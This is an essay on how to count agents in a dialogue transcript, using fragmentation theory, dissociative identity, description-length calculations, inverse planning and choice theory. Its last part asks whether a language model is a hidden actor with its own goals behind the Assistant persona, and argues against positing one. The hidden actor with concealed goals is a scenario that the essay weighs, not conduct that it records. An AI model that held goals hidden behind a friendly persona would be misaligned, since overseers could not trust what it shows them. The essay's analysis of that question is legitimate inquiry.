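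The table divides the witness's information but not her desires. Elga and Rayo predict that she will try to satisfy her desires using whatever information is available to her in the situation. Their *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021) likewise represents a single state of mind by a family of credence functions, each of which assigns probabilities to claims and is tied to a choice situation. Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021) argues that models of this kind cope better than unified ones with information that guides only some of a person's behaviour.

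If we gave these tables a separate row for every sentence the witness has ever uttered, they would be completely accurate but explain nothing. Elga and Rayo therefore want rows that are fine enough to account for as many of a person's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough for the table to be a reasonably systematic description. Their advice is about dividing one mind, but it works just as well against over-splitting, which means positing more belief-desire patterns than the gain in prediction justifies.

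Fragmentation also exposes a weakness in the test with the secret. Elga and Rayo describe a split-brain patient, whose brain hemispheres can no longer communicate normally. He sees a picture of a chicken on his left and one of a shovel on his right. When asked what he sees, he answers "A shovel", but when asked to hand over a similar object, he hands over a toy chicken. He has, in effect, learned about the chicken in private, and only some of his behaviour shows it. Elga and Rayo treat him as one patient in a divided state of mind. So when information doesn't spread, we know there is a division, but it might be within one agent.

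Ana and Ben both want the best price and differ only in what they know, but they count as two because they are both active in the same situation and each takes the other into account. Ana hides the crack from Ben and guesses how he would react to it. Lewis's fragments, by contrast, took turns depending on the situation. Davidson mentions critics of Freud who object to dividing a person's mind because, if its parts can deceive one another and devise strategies, each part becomes "a little woman, man, or child". Their objection also describes rather well what we look for when we want to know whether there are two people in a boatyard.

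Contradictions can also count against there being any agent at all. Lederman and Mahowald imagine telling a model that someone called Lu is a professor of French history. The model then claims, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard. It may still be useful to attribute that belief to the model, because doing so lets us predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. If its further answers about Lu were radically inconsistent, the attribution would stop helping. If Ana were that erratic about everything, treating her as two agents would not help either, because both would still be erratic.

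### The man who went back for the branch

Davidson gives a different reason not to split too quickly. A man walking in a park stumbles on a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home, it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, goes back, and returns it to the path. Each step is reasonable given what he believed. But suppose he also thinks that going back is not worth the time and trouble, all things considered. Then he acts against his own judgement when he goes back.

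If we divide him into a cautious man who went back and a sensible man who wanted to go home, neither has done anything irrational. The cautious man did what he thought best, and the sensible man didn't get his way. Davidson holds that the puzzling kind of irrationality is a failure of consistency *within a single person*, and there is no such failure when Ana and Ben disagree. If we give the man's conflicting judgement to someone else, we lose the irrationality we wanted to explain.

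Davidson calls one version of this mistake the Medea Principle, after the mother in Greek tragedy who begs her own hand not to kill her children. On this principle, people act against their better judgement only when an alien force overpowers their will. Davidson accepts that this may happen occasionally, but he finds the principle strange as a general account because it implies that the act was not intentional, as if another person had moved the man back to the park.

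He defends, in broad terms, Freud's idea that the mind contains semi-independent structures. But he takes seriously the worry, which he credits to Sartre, that there is no point in holding people responsible if we attribute their acts to parts of them. An interpreter who attributed every unkind remark of Ana's to a second Ana would have the same problem, because Ben would have nobody left to be angry with.

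### How far does an agent reach?

In *The Bounds of Agency*, Carol Rovane (1997) draws the boundaries of an agent by its commitments. She holds that a person exists where there is a commitment to achieving overall rational unity within one point of view. Roughly, a person treats conflicts among her own beliefs and aims as problems she has to resolve. According to Metapsychology's review of the book, Rovane agrees with John Locke that a person is not the same thing as a human animal, but replaces his appeal to the unity of consciousness with commitments to unifying projects.

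It follows that one human being can contain several persons, if parts of that human being pursue their own unifying projects and each part is committed to the norms of rationality, and that several human beings can together make up one group person.

This seems to get the easy cases right. Lewis corrected his beliefs about Nassau Street as soon as he put them together, as someone with a commitment to unity would. Ana feels no duty to give up her plans just because they clash with Ben's. But suppose the siblings ran the boatyard together, discussed every decision until they agreed on one policy, and wrote to customers as "we". Rovane could allow that the partnership was a person in its own right. An interpreter interested only in prediction might agree, because they could predict the letters better from the policy than from either sibling's private wishes. They would still need a separate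 list of Ana's beliefs and desires to predict her complaints about the policy at home.

Prediction and Rovane's view can give different counts for Juliet, an example Elga and Rayo borrow from Eric Schwitzgebel. Juliet has studied the evidence on race and intelligence, and argues sincerely that the races are equally intelligent. Yet most of her unguarded reactions are racist, and when she is hiring an office manager, the black applicants don't seem to her the most capable even if they are. Going by prediction alone, we might posit one Juliet for debates and another for job interviews. On Rovane's view, the count depends on how Juliet responds when a colleague points out the mismatch. If she is ashamed and tries to do better, she is one person who has not yet lived up to her commitment.

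*Fragmentation and the preface paradox* makes a similar point about belief. We can require beliefs to be consistent while denying that they form one unified body. A character may likewise be fragmented and still be trying to become coherent.

For an interpretationist, a commitment would have to show in behaviour like any other attitude, and a short transcript may not contain the relevant behaviour. We can only look for moments when someone catches a character in a contradiction. If Ben says, "Yesterday you told me you loved this boat," and Ana replies that she does but needs the money, she is treating yesterday's remark as hers. This is good evidence for one Ana, especially if positing a second Ana would improve our predictions only slightly. It would be weaker evidence if Ana smoothly explained every contradiction and then went on as before, because such explanations are easy to write in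 fiction.

### Several selves in one person

Some psychiatrists and their patients have had to decide how many selves a real person had. In *Speaking for Our Selves*, Humphrey and Dennett (1989) describe meeting therapists and their patients diagnosed with multiple personality disorder, now called dissociative identity disorder (The Bactra Review, *Brainchildren*). Humphrey and Dennett suggest that a human being normally settles on one "Head of Mind", a sort of spokesman to herself and to others. Sometimes no candidate wins for long, and several take turns.

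They give five conditions for this to be real, and add a sixth that they consider an important factual question but not necessarily a criterion.

| Humphrey and Dennett's condition | Nearest equivalent in a transcript |
|---|---|
| Each self generally has only indirect and intermittent access to the others' memories, attitudes and thoughts, as separate human beings do | A character learns what another one knows by hearing or seeing something |
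| Each self, when present, claims conscious control and regards the actions, experiences and memories as hers | The character says "I" and accepts earlier acts as its own |
| Each self is convinced of her own integrity and importance | The character insists that it is someone in its own right |
| Other people find this convincing too | Other characters treat it as someone |
| The selves are interestingly different in style, and very likely in physiology | The characters differ in what they want, believe and sound like |
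| The splitting generally happened before therapy | The character existed before a user or reader suggested it |

The condition about access carries over best, and is close to what we check when we tell Ana a secret. The conditions about control, conviction and convincing others carry over poorly, because a user can get a model to give almost any character a passionate speech about being its own person. Even with real patients, Humphrey and Dennett were surprised at how easily they went along with it. When one patient switched three times in half an hour, they found themselves addressing her as a man, a woman and a child in turn.

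One therapist told Humphrey and Dennett that a patient's selves were often more or less identical apart from their memories. If so, a difference in style, such as a new accent, would be a poor guide to the number of selves, and so would the lack of one. Humphrey and Dennett compare the better method to a Bible scholar's way of working out how many people wrote a text. If the speech falls into clusters that we can't easily interpret as coming from a single self, it may make best sense as the speech of several. We used much the same method on Mr Doyle's notes.

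They knew of no case that met all their conditions. In particular, they thought there was only weak evidence that people outside the clinic had noticed separate selves, and they worried that therapists might be producing the selves they found. A therapist might suggest that some other part of the patient is to blame for her troubles, and another part might then appear under hypnosis. The new part would need its own name, and then a character to go with the name.

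A user could do this to Ana in one message, by asking to speak to the part of her that loves the boat. A character called Little Ana might then turn up, with a childish way of talking and a horror of brokers. Humphrey and Dennett would not dismiss her just because someone had suggested her. They hold that selves which arise from therapy can be as real as any others, and that we can have the same grounds for assigning several selves to one person as for assigning one self to a normal person. If Little Ana goes on to want things Ana doesn't and remember things Ana can't, we should count her as a second pattern from then on, but we should not conclude that there were already two patterns on the first page.

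A patient has one body and one legal name, so we assume one self until we have good evidence for more, but the story introduces Ana and Ben as two people, so we assume two until their lines give us reason to doubt it. Forgetting the first assumption probably makes it easier to divide a patient's conversation among too many selves, and trusting the second probably makes it easier to overlook that Pip and Col are a chorus.

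### Charity pulls both ways

Interpreters usually try to be charitable, which here means attributing beliefs and desires that make sense of what someone does. They have little choice, since, as Davidson points out, even the man who went back for the branch had a reason, and we could not see his return as intentional without one. But there are two easy ways to make everyone come out perfectly rational, and they give opposite counts.

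We can split Ana into several agents by assigning anything she does that doesn't fit to another agent for whom it was sensible. But if she has forty lines, we could end up with forty agents, each reasonable for one line, and none of them would help us predict the forty-first.

We can also merge the two patterns, since Ana's case for selling the boat and Ben's case for keeping it make sense together if they come from one agent who wants to write a lively quarrel. Whether one pattern lies behind all the voices is a serious question. But we can't predict from that desire alone which sibling will steer the other away from the pump. We would have to add that the agent is portraying a woman who knows about the crack and a man who doesn't, and we would then still be keeping two lists.

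A reader may also be tempted to merge patterns within a single character. Davidson uses the name "Plato Principle" for the doctrine that no intentional action can be internally irrational. A reader who followed it would insist that a hidden plan made sense of everything Ana did, and would keep making the plan more elaborate even after it became simpler to admit that she was being foolish.

So an interpreter has to accept some irrationality. Suppose that, near the end of the scene, Ana runs her hand along the rail and says their father would have hated to see the boat go. A minute later she asks Ben for the broker's number. It is enough to add to Ana's list that she misses her father, so we don't need to posit both a loyal daughter and a businesswoman. A second Ana would be worth considering if the loyal daughter kept turning up, proposed a sail on Saturday as though she had never heard of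 the crack, and was astonished to find a broker in the yard.

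## Can the number of patterns be calculated?

So far, we have had to judge whether positing a second Ana improves our predictions enough to justify the added complexity. The theory of data compression lets us measure both the improvement and the complexity in bits, so in simple cases we can calculate which number of patterns gives the shortest total description of the patterns and the text. We still have to decide what to measure, and the answer can depend heavily on that decision.

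### Forty lines about a boat

The description length of some data is the number of bits needed to state a model and then state the data using that model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes the most direct way to calculate it, the two-part code. A sender first transmits the model, then transmits the data using the model's probabilities. An outcome with probability p under the model takes −log₂ p bits. A fair coin toss takes one bit, an outcome with a probability of 90% takes about 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 10% takes about 3.3. The sender chooses the model with the lowest total, so a model that takes more bits to state than another must reduce the bits needed for the data by at least as many.

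Suppose a longer version of the boat scene has forty lines that favour either selling or keeping the boat, twenty from each sibling. We record only which option each line favours. Ana favours selling in 18 of her 20 lines and Ben in 2 of his. The sender and the receiver both know who speaks each line.

We first give both siblings a single disposition, meaning a fixed tendency to favour selling. Half of the forty lines favour it, so each line is as unpredictable as a coin toss, and encoding all forty takes 40 bits. The sender must also state the proportion. A common approximation for the length of a proportion estimated from n lines is ½·log₂ n bits, because n lines let us distinguish only about √n different values. For forty lines that is 2.7 bits, which brings the total to 42.7.

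If each sibling has a separate disposition, Ana's 18 expected lines take 0.15 bits each to encode and her two surprising lines take 3.3 bits each, for a total of 9.4 bits. Ben's lines also take 9.4 bits. Stating the two proportions takes another ½·log₂ 20 = 2.2 bits each.

We can also split Ana in two, say into an early Ana and a late Ana who each favour selling in nine lines out of ten.

| Account of the forty lines | Bits for the lines | Bits for the proportions | Total |
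|---|---|---|---|
| One disposition | 40.0 | 2.7 | 42.7 |
| Ana and Ben | 18.8 | 4.3 | 23.1 |
| Early Ana, late Ana and Ben | 18.8 | 5.5 | 24.2 |

We rounded the totals after adding. The description with two dispositions is the shortest. Including a second Ana, which is the simplest form of over-splitting, adds 1.2 bits without shortening the encoding of the lines, because both Anas behave alike.

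The first comparison is much more secure than the second. Each bit saved doubles the odds, so the 19.6 bits between the first two rows amount to odds of nearly 800,000 to one in favour of separating the siblings. The odds against dividing Ana are only a little better than two to one. If she had favoured selling in all ten of her early lines and eight of her late ones, the divided account would have come to 22.1 bits, one bit shorter than the undivided account. But a sender would also have to specify where the early Ana stops. If that could be after any of her first nineteen lines, specifying it takes log₂ 19 = 4.2 bits, which makes the undivided account shorter again.

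Our figure for the bits needed to state a proportion is approximate, and rough for samples of ten or twenty lines. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* points out that the result of a two-part code depends on how precisely we choose to state the parameters. It also mentions an alternative, the prequential code, which never states the parameters. One simple version predicts each line from the speaker's earlier lines. If Ana has spoken m times and favoured selling in s of them, we give her next line a probability of (s + 1)/(m + 2) of favouring selling. Her first line therefore has a probability of 1/2, and the predictions improve as she talks. With this code, one disposition takes 42.4 bits, two take 23.9, and dividing Ana brings the total to 25.5. The order is the same as before, which is some reassurance that the approximation did not produce it.

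The totals so far also leave out the bits needed to tell the receiver how many dispositions to expect. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives a code for whole numbers in which k takes 2·log₂ k + 1 bits. This adds 1 bit for one disposition, 3 for two and 4.2 for three. The totals become 43.7, 26.1 and 28.4 bits, so the description with two dispositions, Ana and Ben, is still the shortest, by 2.3 bits.

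### When nobody marks the speakers

The calculation so far assumed that the receiver already had the speakers' names. Suppose instead that the transcript is an unbroken run of remarks with no names, and that only the side each remark takes indicates who is speaking. To use two dispositions, the sender must now specify which one produced each line. If the speakers follow no order, that takes one bit per line, or 40 bits. The total is then 63.1 bits with two dispositions and 42.7 with one, so one disposition gives the shorter description.

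The receiver could not use the second disposition for anything, because with no names and no order, "Ana or Ben spoke, and we don't know which" predicts the next line no better than a coin flip. The result therefore need not be a defect in the method, even though there are still two siblings in the yard.

The order of speakers in real dialogue is usually somewhat predictable. If the siblings strictly alternate, one bit specifies who goes first and the rest follows, so the description with two dispositions takes 24.1 bits. If they mostly alternate, the length depends on how often a reader who expects alternation would be wrong. With two wrong guesses in forty, the labels take about 14 bits, including those needed to specify the proportion of exceptions, and the total is 37.2. With four wrong guesses, the total is 44.5, and a single disposition takes fewer bits. So a small change in how regularly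 the siblings take turns could change the count, even if what each sibling wants stays the same. We should therefore use any cues in the transcript that distinguish the speakers, including names, forms of address and the narrator's "she said".

The calculation also does not show whose dispositions these are. If one storyteller decides to make Ana favour selling nine times in ten and Ben one time in ten, every line has the same probability as it would if Ana and Ben were two independent siblings with those dispositions.

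### From a disposition to beliefs and desires

A belief-desire pattern requires much more than a disposition. A coin weighted to land heads nine times in ten has the same disposition as Ana, but it has no desires. A disposition becomes a belief-desire pattern only when the choices also shift with information, in the direction we would expect from the beliefs and desires.

We can calculate this in bits too. Suppose Ben's two lines in favour of selling are his last two, and he found the crack just before them. If we treat him as having a fixed tendency, encoding his lines takes 11.5 bits, including those for the proportion of exceptions, and more than half of the total is for these two lines. Suppose instead that he wants to keep the boat only if it is sound, and believes it is sound until he looks under the floorboards. This predicts all twenty lines. We still need 2.2 bits for the proportion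 of exceptions, although it is now zero. If the story contains 32 events that might have changed his mind, specifying which one did takes 5 more bits. The total is 7.2 bits, a saving of a little over four.

Someone could shorten the description just as much without mentioning beliefs or desires, by treating Ben as a mechanism that changes from "keep" to "sell" when the word "crack" appears. One discovery isn't enough to decide between the two descriptions. If a surveyor then says that the crack is only in the paint, Ben should want to keep the boat again, and if Ana offers to pay for the repair, he should at least hesitate. The description of his beliefs and desires covers these cases with little or no added length, while the mechanism needs a new rule for each.

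Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this comparison into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They call a system a device when they describe it directly by its responses to inputs, and an agent when they describe it by the goal it pursues. They start with even odds on the two descriptions and use Bayes' rule to update them based on what the system does. They expect a thermostat to be a borderline case, because "if it is cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A program that plays Go well may be purely reactive, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its responses.

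Their experiments used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond to the kind of square in front of it and its own last move, which gives 24 situations and around 10¹⁴ possible tables of responses. An agent had one of the four balloons as its goal and usually took a best step towards it. They scored each description by −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the triangle's path, so lower is better and one unit is about 1.44 bits. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description scored 18.0 and the agent description 37.5. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent description scored 11.3 and the device description 18.2. The agent description also scored better on a wandering route that took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. Both descriptions fitted random movement badly.

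In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. On this path, where a lower score is better, an agent with a single goal scored 92.1, the device scored 64.5, and an agent that could occasionally switch goals scored 30.3. So a reader who assumes a single unchanging goal may conclude that there is no agent. Similarly, if the speakers in the boatyard dialogue were unmarked, a reader who tried to fit one set of desires to both siblings might decide that the dialogue was mere reaction.

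Orseau and colleagues did not use this to count agents. They assume "a clearly identified system", and only one thing moves on their grid. Most of the work in counting the agents in a transcript is identifying the systems.

### Working backwards from actions to goals

The agent half of that comparison draws on a method from cognitive science. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) studies how people guess one another's goals. It begins with the example of a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically, have changed her mind about where to go, or have finished one errand and started another.

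Their model starts with planning. If we know someone's goal and surroundings, we can work out roughly what they will do, allowing for some mistakes. Bayes' rule then lets us work backwards:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal)

For example, suppose we think Ana is equally likely to want to sell the boat and to want to keep it. She steers Ben away from the pump. If we think a seller in her position would do this 80% of the time and a keeper 20% of the time, the odds that she wants to sell become four to one. A second evasion of the same kind, if independent of the first, makes them sixteen to one. (The percentages are again invented.)

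Baker and colleagues tested the model with animations of figures moving through simple mazes. They asked people what a figure's goal was as it moved, what its goal had been earlier, and what it would do next. They compared the answers with the predictions of several versions of the model, including some in which goals could change along the way or contain subgoals. They read the results as evidence that people infer goals in an approximately rational way and are flexible about what a goal can be.

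The versions they tested assume that each figure sees the whole maze, so its beliefs always match its surroundings. This is a serious limitation for our purposes. When both siblings want the best price and only Ana knows about the crack, they differ only in their beliefs, and a model that assumed both knew about it would have trouble explaining why Ben calls for a surveyor. They also sketch a more general version in which beliefs depend on what someone has been able to see, but leave the implementation for later. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to several agents at once, so that the model could infer that one was trying to help or hinder another. This is closer to a quarrel about a boat, but the model is still given the set of agents in advance.

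### Several goals and no labels

Inverse reinforcement learning is a related engineering problem in which the task is to recover a reward function from behaviour. A reward function gives a number for how good each situation or action is. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues note in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (2011) that infinitely many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. For example, any behaviour is optimal for someone who is indifferent to everything. Practical methods look for a reward function that also explains why the person did not do something else.

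Babeş-Vroman and colleagues considered a driver who drives safely to the shop one day and rushes to a meeting on another, with no labels showing the goal of each journey. Their method starts with a random guess at the goals. It calculates how well each goal explains each journey, re-estimates each goal from the journeys it explains best, and repeats these two steps. This sorts the journeys by goal, but the user has to choose the maximum number of goals in advance.

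Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, removed that requirement by inferring the number of reward functions together with the functions themselves. In a simulation of driving on a three-lane road, with journeys from three agents, their method found an average of 3.1 or 3.3 groups, depending on the prior assumptions about rewards. The earlier method found an average of 2.2 when limited to three groups and 3.1 when limited to six. The number of sets of goals can therefore be recovered from unlabelled behaviour, at least when the agents differ clearly and the researchers know the rules of the agents' environment.

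A natural way to apply this to a story would be to treat everything one speaker says in a scene as a journey. Choi and Kim assume that the reward function stays fixed within each journey, so the speaker's desires could not change mid-scene. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that divides the observations themselves into smaller groups, each with a simpler reward function. But each group need not be a separate agent. If Ana walks to the office for a form and then to the shed for a pen, two simple goals may describe her walk better than one complicated goal, even though she is one agent.

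All of these methods also divide behaviour by what the agents want. None of those tested on unlabelled behaviour would distinguish two speakers who had the same desire but different information.

### How many patterns to expect beforehand

A method that infers the number of groups must start with some expectation about that number. Choi and Kim use a rule called the Chinese restaurant process. Customers enter a restaurant one at a time. Each joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new table with probability proportional to a number α, called the concentration. Here the customers are lines of dialogue and the tables are patterns.

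When i lines have already found tables, the next one starts a new table with probability α/(α + i). Adding this up over n lines gives the expected number of patterns:

expected patterns = α/α + α/(α + 1) + α/(α + 2) + … + α/(α + n − 1)

For forty lines, this comes to about 4.3 when α is 1 and about 1.4 when α is 0.1. The probability that all forty lines belong to one pattern is one in forty when α is 1 and about two in three when α is 0.1. Someone who chooses α is therefore already assuming a good deal about how many patterns the boatyard transcript contains before reading it.

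How much this matters depends on what we seat at the tables. If we seat the forty lines one by one, ignoring who speaks them, the rule assigns a probability to every way of dividing them up. With α at 1, the division that gives Ana her twenty lines and Ben his is less probable than a single table by a factor of about 1.4 trillion, or 40.3 bits. This is nearly the same as the 40 bits needed to label unmarked lines, and for the same reason. Using separate dispositions shortens the description of the lines by only about 21 bits, which isn't enough to make up for it.

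If we trust the names and seat whole speakers, there are only two customers. With α at 1, Ben is as likely to start a new table as to join Ana's. With α at 0.1, the odds are ten to one that he joins her, a preference of 3.3 bits. Treating them separately saves well over 3.3 bits, so a reasonable choice of α hardly affects the count for named speakers with plenty to say. It matters far more for someone like the passer-by with the dog, whose one remark provides too little evidence to overcome any preference for fewer patterns.

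### The fewest preferences that explain a set of choices

Economists usually explain a person's choices by a preference ordering, a ranking of the options from best to worst. They came to the problem of counting because some choices don't fit any single ranking. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) gives an example from Luce and Raiffa, in which a diner chooses chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ranking of the three dishes explains both choices, but two rankings do, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without.

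Kalai and colleagues ask for the smallest number of rankings such that every choice is the top available option in at least one of them. If there are N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough. The proof uses an option b that the person does not choose when everything is available. For each other option, there is a ranking that puts it first and b second. If the person chooses something other than b, the ranking with that option first explains the choice. If the person chooses b, some other option must have been unavailable, and the ranking with that option first and b second explains the choice.

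Enough rankings can explain anyone's choices, so finding a set of rankings that fits proves nothing by itself. But the paper also shows that as N grows, the proportion of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks to zero. So if two or three rankings explain someone's choices among a great many options, the fit is very unlikely to be an accident.

The smallest number can still be misleading. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, so as not to look greedy, follows one simple rule. But explaining the choices by rankings of slice size takes log₂ N rankings, rounded up, where N is the number of slices, so eight slices require three rankings. A voter who always picks the median candidate may simply be balancing two opposed considerations each time, but with a hundred candidates, explaining the choices takes more than 40 rankings and possibly as many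 as 91. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the minimal explanation does not match the intuitive one in these cases.

Even the diner example is awkward for counting agents. The usual explanation, which they mention, is that frog's legs on the menu suggest a good kitchen, where the steak is worth ordering. On this explanation, the diner is one person with one set of desires, whose beliefs changed on seeing the menu. Two rankings describe the choices correctly, but counting them gives two diners instead of one.

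Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, applied the idea to real consumers. They looked for the smallest number of groups into which they could divide the data so that, under standard economic theory, a single set of preferences could explain all the choices in each group. For a data set of 500 observations, four or five groups were enough. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, describes the observations as purchases of different kinds of milk by 500 Danish households, and reports that no single set of preferences could account for more than two-thirds of the data.

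Finding the smallest number can take a computer a long time. Cosaert (2019), in *What Types are There?*, showed that one version of the problem is the same as colouring a graph. We draw a dot for each consumer and a line between any two whose choices no single set of preferences could produce, then colour the dots so that no line joins two of the same colour. The number of types is the fewest colours needed. Nobody knows a fast way to find this number for large graphs in general.

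Liang objects that the fewest-rankings method takes every choice at face value. A person with one set of preferences who sometimes makes mistakes may seem to need many rankings, even if a single one explains nearly everything. She proposes choosing the number of rankings, k, that minimises

k + λ × (number of choices left unexplained)

A ranking then has to explain at least 1/λ choices that would otherwise count as errors. The fifth group in the milk data explains only eight of the 500 observations, and she argues that it is fitting noise. Requiring each group to explain at least ten observations would remove it. She proves that, given enough data, her method recovers the true number with high probability under certain conditions, which include rare errors and preferences that differ enough. *A Non-Parametric Approach to Heterogeneity Analysis* (2025) continues this work with a statistical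 test, and applies it to grocery spending.

This is close to what we did with the boat. Liang's 1/λ is a penalty for each pattern, measured in choices instead of bits, and two lines out of character aren't enough to count a second self for Ana. As with the penalty in bits, we need a basis for setting λ. It should depend on how often people make mistakes, which an analyst may not know.

The count can also miss agents even when there are no mistakes. Liang gives an example with three rankings of three options, in which every choice the third ranking would produce also fits at least one of the other two. Similarly, a cousin in the boatyard might agree with Ana on some questions and with Ben on the rest. If the lines don't name their speakers, each of the cousin's lines could have come from Ana or Ben, so the fewest-rankings method finds only two people. Labelling the lines with names would reveal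 the cousin's mix of opinions.

If several selves may take part in each choice, the danger is instead that they can explain too much. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* studies models that combine several sets of preferences to produce every decision. Under one added assumption, these models generally need at most five "reasons" for each "mistake". Someone who used all five each time could explain almost anything Ana did as the joint choice of several selves.

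### Trying it on a transcript

The experiments above used mazes, grids, simulated roads and records of what people bought. None used a conversation with several speakers. Choi and Kim mention earlier work that used inverse reinforcement learning to build simulated users for testing dialogue systems. That work is closer to the transcript case, but simulating one user is a different task from finding out how many speakers a text contains.

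*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) also measures goal-directedness directly, by separating what a model is able to do from how far it uses those abilities towards a goal it has been given. A model might fail at a task because it can't do one of the steps or because it doesn't fully use the abilities it has, and only the second failure suggests weak goal-directedness. This measure would help in deciding how seriously to take the Assistant's efforts on a user's behalf. It would not reveal Ana's goal, since the researchers supply the goal at the start, and it scores the model rather than each voice.

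In a maze, a researcher can calculate how likely each step is for someone with a given goal. For a line of dialogue, we would need the probability that someone who wants to sell the boat, and knows about the crack, would say exactly that. A language model could supply such probabilities. We could give it the scene up to one of Ana's lines and record the probability of the words she actually says, then do the same after adding a note of her beliefs and desires:

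gain in bits = log₂ P(line | scene, note) − log₂ P(line | scene)

If the note makes her line four times as probable, the gain is two bits. We could add up the gains over her lines, subtract the note's length in bits, and repeat this with Ben's note in place of hers. This is our suggestion, not an established procedure. If the model has already inferred Ana's aims from the scene, the note would gain little even though her aims matter a great deal. A fairer baseline would be a version of the scene without the evidence of what she wants, but someone would have to decide what to leave out.

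### What the total depends on

We recorded only whether each line favours selling, which discarded nearly everything the siblings said. If we had encoded every word instead, most of the bits would have described vocabulary and phrasing. Pip and Col, the two deckhands with the same desires and knowledge, might then have been counted as two dispositions because of a difference in voice, such as Col's swearing. To count belief-desire patterns, we have to encode choices that beliefs and desires affect, and a reader has to identify these before any calculation begins.

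The result also depends on the language used to state the model. We counted 2.2 bits for a disposition because we assumed that the receiver already knew we were discussing a boat and two options. By a common rough estimate, English carries about one bit per letter once the context is clear. If the sender had to state a second set of desires in English, "wants to sell the boat" would therefore use up nearly all of the 19.6 bits that the second disposition saved.

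*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) points out that a two-part code can be specified in many ways, and that the prior, meaning the probabilities we assign to models beforehand, determines the length of each model's description. Universal codes can express any regularity that a computer could find, and the lengths they give agree up to an additive constant. This constant does not depend on the data, so it hardly matters for a very long text, but for forty lines it could easily exceed everything we have calculated.

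Orseau and colleagues discuss the same dependence in deciding whether a system is an agent or a device. In a sufficiently general language, a device description can contain an interpreter for agents, so the shortest device description of a system is never longer than its agent description plus the interpreter. They also consider priors that take account of how long a description takes to run, or of what a particular observer knows and can compute. They call the resulting probability subjective, but note that under a universal prior the initial bias fades quickly as more behaviour is observed.

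In the boat scene, for example, separating Ana from Ben saves about half a bit per line, while the number of bits needed to state their dispositions hardly rises as the scene gets longer. If a strict reader required any second pattern to save an extra 50 bits, forty lines would not justify one. The siblings would have to argue, in the same proportions, for about a hundred lines.

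## Is there one pattern behind all the voices?

The totals for the forty lines about the boat would be the same if one storyteller had made up both siblings, so we need other evidence to tell whether the siblings are agents in their own right or parts that something else is playing. We can start with a case in which we know that people are playing parts.

### Two players and two characters

In Keeling and Street's game of Dungeons & Dragons, Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza. The Queen thinks things were better before bards came to court, and she snaps at Cadenza whenever he speaks out of turn. Cadenza follows her everywhere and answers every question with a rambling treatise on the meaning of life.

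A complete physical description of the game would cover the activity in both players' brains and the rolls of the dice, but nobody could use it. Callum can predict the Queen's next move from her wish to keep order at court, but not from Roberta's neurons. On this evidence, there seem to be four minds at the table, one for each player and one for each character.

Keeling and Street point out that we could predict the game equally well without attributing minds to the characters. Roberta wants to keep the game going and to enjoy herself, and she has beliefs about what the Queen is like. Anyone who knows this can predict what Roberta will say as the Queen. Keeling and Street prefer this model partly because it assumes only two minds. It also applies more widely, since it still works when nobody is playing, and it predicts better when the pretence breaks down. If Cadenza started talking about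 the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, Roberta might drop the Queen's voice to discuss what the game allows, because she, unlike the Queen, has opinions about the rules of Dungeons & Dragons.

The point about having fewer minds is weaker than it seems, because Roberta's beliefs about the Queen have to include everything we would have put on the Queen's own list, so the description is hardly any shorter. Most of the support comes from range and broken pretence, which show that we need Roberta's list anyway. Once we have it, a separate list for the Queen adds no information.

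Playing someone is also different from knowing someone well. Ana might be able to predict everything her brother Ben says from her beliefs about him, but he would still not be a part of her. If Roberta decides that the Queen secretly loves music, that becomes true of the Queen, whereas Ana could be wrong to think the same of Ben. So we will call a pattern nested in an agent if the agent's beliefs about it determine what it is like. This wording is ours, but it fits Keeling and Street's conclusion that the characters' mental states are nested within the players'.

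### The model as a hidden player

In a chat, the obvious candidate for Roberta's role is the model, since it produces every word that the user doesn't type. Even the term "role-play" suggests a player. Shanahan and colleagues recommend the term as a metaphor that lets us use words like "knows" without ascribing human characteristics that models lack. Others take the player more literally and picture the model as a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a friendly mask.

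One of Keeling and Street's two reasons for rejecting the shoggoth is that no single thing does the acting, because several copies of a model, or several different models, may contribute to one character. This argument is surprising given their reply to Birch, who calls the lasting companion an illusion. They hold that a character can survive switches between copies or models because its psychology is a pattern in the conversation. A hidden actor could presumably survive them too, especially if every copy of the model had the same hidden goals.

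Keeling and Street's other reason is better. If there is an actor, we should learn something about it when it stops acting. When Roberta stops playing the Queen, we meet a person with her own character and plans. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the labels that normally set out a conversation. The model continued the text as if it were a computer file, and included the version number of the programming language. Keeling and Street take results like this as a sign that the model has no coherent psychology apart from the Assistant's.

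The Assistant can also break down during a conversation. If a user asks an AI assistant to repeat a word such as "company" many times, the output may eventually turn into text that resembles the model's training data. No other agent appears and complains about the task. Marks and colleagues think the model has then stopped portraying the Assistant and gone back to producing plausible text.

An interpretationist has no reason to count an actor whose goals never affect the text, because assuming it exists doesn't improve any prediction. This includes a clever actor that might stay hidden even on these occasions.

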